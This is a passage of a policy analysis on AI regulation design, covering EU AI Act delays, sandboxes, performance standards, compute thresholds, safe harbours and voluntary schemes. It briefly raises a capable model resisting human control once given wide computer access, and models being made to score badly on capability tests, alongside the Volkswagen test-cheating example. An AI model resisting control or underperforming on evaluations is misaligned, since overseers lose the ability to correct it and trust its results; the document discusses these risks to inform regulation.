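In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules put European companies at a disadvantage. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, by the German digital industry association Bitkom, also asked for 24 more months for high-risk systems because the standards were late. The Commission at first refused any pause. Four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules until standards and other support were available, for at most 16 months, according to eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings*.

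Digital-rights groups, including the network European Digital Rights, opposed the delay because it would leave people without protection for longer. Civil society organisations in the study by Hacker and colleagues wanted to close loopholes in the Act, especially on biometric surveillance, instead of reopening it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) questions whether such AI counts as innovation. If it doesn't, keeping it off the market is a benefit of the law rather than a cost. This argument works for tools that discriminate, but it doesn't cover fair tools whose developers can't afford to prove that they are fair.

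The companies and civil society groups that Hacker and colleagues consulted both wanted timely guidance and harmonised standards.

Like the earlier cost estimates, the European Commission's estimate of savings from simpler rules is easy to misread. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) predicts savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but this covers data and cybersecurity rules as well as AI. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* quotes the full €5 billion in a paper about the AI proposal alone. eeNews Europe reports that simpler documentation for AI would save smaller companies €225 million a year. The remaining €150 billion in its headline would come from digital wallets for businesses, a figure that assumes every company adopts one, according to the European Commission's *Digital package*.

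All these estimates measure the cost of paperwork. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the 2021 study for counting only compliance costs and omitting effects on things such as consumer trust and market uncertainty. For example, if a clear standard persuaded more hospitals to buy X-ray software, the extra sales could offset some of the supplier's costs.

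British ministers rely on this argument, but there is little evidence of how large the effect is. When the Office for National Statistics asked UK firms in 2023 what stopped them from adopting AI, the most common answers were difficulty finding a use for it (39%), cost (21%) and a lack of expertise (16%). Most firms therefore seem to face more basic obstacles than a lack of standards.

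## Which designs lower the cost to innovators and still give assurance?

Most firms may have bigger obstacles to using AI than standards, but complying with the EU's high-risk rules could cost a ten-person start-up more than a tenth of its first-year revenue. A government can reduce that cost by making good evidence cheaper to produce, for instance by giving free advice or stating clearly what a regulator will accept. Most designs do some of this, but they also cut costs by accepting weaker evidence, which gives the public less assurance.

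### Supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which companies test new products with a regulator's guidance or temporary relief from some rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since set up their own. The FCA accepts companies in groups and gives each one a case officer, who explains the rules and helps design the trial. The company then offers its product to a limited number of customers. After six months, it submits a report and leaves.

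*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the first five groups of companies in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) regulatory sandbox, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants, and 56 of the accepted companies had usable data. The study compared each company's fundraising before and after entry with that of companies that entered later. Companies raised about 15% more capital after entry, an increase of roughly $700,000. Their chance of raising money in a given quarter, which averaged 6.1%, rose by 3.1 percentage points, or about half.

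The second result is more reliable than the first. Companies raised nothing in most quarters, so the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logarithms. The resulting percentage depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars.

Selection is a larger problem. The FCA picks companies that offer a genuine innovation, and investors might have backed many of them anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones helps, because the FCA accepted both, but a company may apply just when its product is ready for investors. The FCA does not name the applicants it rejects, so outsiders can't compare companies that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed. The problem is worse for the study's finding that about 75% of sandbox companies were still operating in 2022, against 60% of similar companies that never entered.

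Small and young companies gained most, while those whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This suggests that much of the benefit came from legal guidance, which a regulator can give without relaxing any rule. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also found evidence of benefits beyond the companies taking part. Cornelli and colleagues did not measure whether customers were better off, because too little time had passed.

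The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith face no fines for breaching the Act, but they must still compensate anyone they harm. The timing is poor for the company that makes CV-screening software. If it entered a new sandbox on the day of the deadline for a six-month trial, it would finish two months after the high-risk rules started to apply to it.

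The UK is planning two versions of its AI Growth Lab, and the one that already exists only gives advice. It started with legal services. Applications opened on 3 August with support from four bodies, including the solicitors' regulator and the data protection regulator, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) describes plans to add other sectors later in the year. Taking part does not count as regulatory approval, and the law stays the same for participants, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026).

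The second version needs new legislation. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) says ministers want powers to change or switch off rules temporarily for approved companies, and to propose making a change permanent if a trial shows that it is safe and effective. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) says the powers will be ready to use in 2027. In a Lords debate in March (Hansard, 2026), Earl Russell asked whether safety duties would be among the rules that a sandbox could never modify. The minister replied that the lab would have safeguards. The government's guidance provides for time limits, oversight and the ability to stop a trial, but it does not list any laws that the powers could never modify.

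Small trials are also weak evidence for a permanent change in the law. If 500 customers use a product and none suffers serious harm, the 3/n rule shows only that the rate of serious harm is probably below 6 in 1,000. If a million people used the product, as many as 6,000 could be seriously harmed. A sandbox can show that a product works and reveal common faults, but the government would need to keep monitoring after the trial to find rare ones.

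### A required result or a required method

A prescriptive standard specifies what a company must do. For example, it might require the CV company to remove names and photographs before its software scores applicants. This is easy to check but may not work, because the software could infer an applicant's sex from a school or a hobby. A performance standard might instead limit the gap in wrongful rejections between men and women, and let the company find the cheapest way to meet the limit. A small company may still prefer a prescriptive standard, because it doesn't have to develop its own method and prove that the method works. Building codes often offer both by stating a required result and listing methods that count as achieving it.

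Letting companies choose how to meet a standard is safe only if the test is good. Emissions regulators limited nitrogen oxides from diesel cars and let carmakers decide how to meet the limit, but they measured emissions in a laboratory, using fixed driving patterns. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully applied the pollution controls only during the test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to two of the company's cars, drove them on ordinary roads and measured emissions up to 35 times the US limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

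The EU responded by adding a road test in 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to give carmakers time to adapt and partly because portable equipment is less precise. If AI regulators moved from fixed benchmarks to surprise tests of live services, the tests would be harder to cheat but their results would vary more, so regulators might also have to allow a wider margin.

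New Zealand's leaky buildings show what can happen when nobody can measure the required result in time. In the early 1990s, the country replaced many detailed building rules with a code that required walls to keep out damaging water. Builders adopted new cladding, often with no gap behind it for moisture to drain away. Later, many also used untreated timber, which rotted quickly once wet. Councils and private certifiers approved many of these houses with too little evidence that the walls would work, and the faults appeared only after years. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

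New Zealand kept its performance-based code but tightened the checks and wrote more detailed approved methods, including a drainage gap for riskier walls. The same combination makes sense for AI. The CV company can calculate its selection rates within weeks, so a standard can require a result. Nobody can measure in advance whether a very capable model will resist human control once it has wide access to other computers. A standard for such models therefore also needs to require precautions, such as limits on that access, even though these would rule out some useful designs.

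### Duties that grow with risk, size or ability

Rules can also spare companies and products that pose little danger. Small firms have a good claim to relief because compliance burdens them more. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend around eighteen times as much time per employee complying with regulation as medium-sized firms do.

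A missed tumour is equally dangerous whether the X-ray software comes from a company with ten employees or ten thousand. Relief for small companies should therefore reduce fees and paperwork but leave the required detection rate unchanged. The AI Act mostly does this. It gives small companies simpler documentation and lower fees for outside assessments, but holds their systems to the same accuracy requirements.

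Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it, as French firms did when extra duties began at 50 employees. Suppose AI duties cost £100,000 a year once a company has 50 employees, and each employee adds £10,000 to annual profit (both figures are invented). A company with 49 employees would have to hire ten more to get back to its original profit. If the cost instead rose by £5,000 with each new employee until it reached £100,000, every hire would still add to profit. Gradual duties are therefore better for growth, though harder to write and enforce.

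Lawmakers often treat the computing power used to train the most advanced models as a rough measure of their ability. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover only developers that have both trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. The plan would therefore exempt nearly every start-up.

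Thresholds like these go out of date. ARI accepts that better methods may allow a model trained with less computing power to match today's best, so it wants regular reviews and eventually a threshold based on what a model can do.

Falling computing prices could also let some developers of large models escape the law. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ calculations, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations costs $100 million. If a dollar bought twice as many, the run would cost $50 million, and a developer that trained little else could exceed the compute threshold but stay below the cost threshold. Regulators could prevent this by covering developers that meet either condition, but that would bring in more small developers.

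A threshold based on a model's ability would track the danger more closely, but it would give developers a reason to make the model score badly on the test. It would also need a test that can distinguish between the best models, which Anthropic's tests of AI research ability no longer do.

### Faster revision

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks regulation will have to become more flexible to keep pace with AI. Full consensus standards are poorly suited to this because many countries must agree on the whole text. International committees also publish shorter-lived documents. A technical specification needs two-thirds support within the committee and is reviewed after three years, instead of five for a full standard. A publicly available specification needs only a simple majority and normally lasts no more than six years.

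These documents suit test methods that experts expect to change, but fewer people will have examined the text, so mistakes and one-sided clauses are more likely. In the EU, following a specification also gives companies no presumption of conformity. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament, and relies on the Code of Practice instead.

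Frequent revision also burdens small companies. If a new version came out every six months and one engineer needed three weeks to learn and apply it, keeping up would take more than a tenth of that engineer's year.

Review dates force a regulator or committee to decide whether a rule still works. Under ARI's plan, the regulator would update minimum standards on a fixed cycle, and the law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The level of safety could rise at each review but never fall. This would stop developers from quietly weakening their commitments, but it would make early mistakes hard to undo. ARI would let the regulator relax technical requirements if the public's safety margin did not shrink, which assumes that someone can measure that margin.

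The most promising approach is to separate the parts of a standard that become outdated quickly from those that don't. The standard can define the property, the statistics and the decision rule, while a testing body replaces the questions and adjusts details such as how much computing power a model may use during the test. Replacing the questions regularly also makes leaked ones less useful.

But new questions may be harder than the old ones, which would make the same pass mark stricter. Testers can check for this by running the same reference models on both sets. If the models average 92% on the old questions and 87% on the new ones, a pass mark of 90% should fall to about 85%. The reference models must not have seen the old questions in training, because memorised answers would make the old set look easier than it was. The testing body should publish these comparisons, because otherwise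 it could change the pass mark without anyone noticing.

### A legal reward for compliance

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it follows a recognised standard. Ohio passed a safe harbour law for cybersecurity in 2018. If a customer sues a company for poor security after a data breach, the company can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a framework such as NIST's. Following the framework is voluntary, but the legal defence gives companies a reason to do it. The EU's presumption of conformity is a related incentive.

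Safe harbours are most useful to small companies, which can't afford long legal arguments about what "reasonable" means. But if the standard is weak, the company can escape liability while the person it harmed gets nothing. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives a defence to companies that discover their own violations through internal review, if they substantially comply with a recognised framework, such as NIST's guidance on managing AI risk. NIST deliberately left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so a company could follow the guidance carefully and still accept too much.

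A narrow safe harbour reduces assurance less than a broad one. It can be limited to the property that the standard addresses. Following EN 18286, the EU's quality-management standard, would then help the CV company answer a complaint about its procedures but not one about unfair rejections. The protection can also end when the company substantially changes the model or learns of a danger that the standard doesn't address. The EU's sandboxes set a different limit: they protect participants from fines but not from claims by people they harm.

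ARI would give developers no safe harbour. It might limit private assessors' liability at first, while the government also examined the same developers, but would reduce that protection once the public depended on the assessors' work. Stern found that published guidelines shortened approval times for medical devices, which suggests that regulators can give companies much of the certainty they want by saying in advance what evidence they will accept.

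### Voluntary first, binding later

A voluntary period lets testers find the faults in a standard before anyone has to obey it, which is the main argument for AISI's approach. But the binding stage may never come, because the companies it would affect benefit from waiting. A government therefore needs to say at the start what would trigger the switch to binding rules. Two recent American proposals help show what those conditions could be.

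The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) aims to strengthen a voluntary scheme that the president created by executive order in June 2026. US agencies use a secret test of cyber ability to decide which models the scheme covers. They then ask participating developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to these models before releasing them to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with technical expertise can catch a mistake.

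The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but the centres already have the secure buildings and technical staff needed.

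ARI's plan would bind the largest developers from the beginning. Only the role of private assessors would change over time:

1. The government examines every covered developer itself.
2. For each kind of risk, a private assessor chosen by the developer also carries out an examination.
3. Two private assessors examine the developer for each kind of risk. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

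The government would move beyond the first stage for a kind of risk only after an official had certified, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited assessors existed. Developers would pay the assessors through a fund run by the regulator, as in the Gujarat trial. The assessors would have no direct role in setting the standards, unlike the self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. The government itself would keep doing some examinations and would always decide whether a developer's safety plan was adequate. This protects the scheme if a good market for assessors never develops, but the government would have to keep hiring people who can test the most advanced models.

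Drawing on both proposals, a government could make a voluntary standard binding once it met these conditions:

- Two independent laboratories can test the same system and get the same result within a stated margin.
- An official has certified that there are enough competent assessors for the risk in question.
- The criteria for passing are public, even if the test questions are secret.
- Some developers whose systems could cause serious harm still do not follow the standard.

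The government should also set a date for an independent report on whether the standard meets the conditions. The EU set a date for its high-risk rules without making sure that the standards would be ready, and had to postpone the rules. British ministers promised binding rules without giving a date or conditions, which left companies unsure what to expect. Duties that don't depend on a finished test, such as reporting serious incidents, could start immediately.

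### The designs compared

Nobody has tested these designs against one another for AI, so the ratings in the table are judgements. A government could combine several of them. For example, a performance standard could require less paperwork from small firms and use test questions that change every few months.

| Design | Cost to small firms | Speed of updating | Resistance to gaming | Strength of assurance |
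|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory sandbox | Low, but places are limited | Fast | Moderate, because a regulator watches the trial | Weak for rare harms |
| Sandbox that relaxes rules | Low, but places are limited | Fast for a trial, slower for a permanent change | Moderate | Weak for rare harms, with less legal protection during the trial |
| Performance standard | Low if the test is cheap, high if firms must devise their own | New methods need no revision | Poor if the test is predictable | Strong if the test reflects real use |
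| Prescriptive standard | Predictable, but may rule out cheaper methods | Slow | Moderate, because firms can follow the wording and miss the purpose | Moderate |
| Duties scaled to risk, size or ability | Low below the threshold | Thresholds need regular review | Poor near the threshold | Strong above the threshold, weak below it |
| Short technical specification | Moderate, because firms must keep up with new versions | Fast | Moderate | Moderate, because fewer people have checked it |
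| Separately updated test set | Moderate, because of repeat testing | Very fast | Good against leaked questions | Strong if testers keep the difficulty constant |
| Safe harbour | Low legal costs | Depends on the standard | Poor if the standard covers only paperwork | No stronger than the standard |
| Voluntary first, binding later | Low at first | Fast at first | Poor until the rules bind | Weak at first, stronger if the switch happens |
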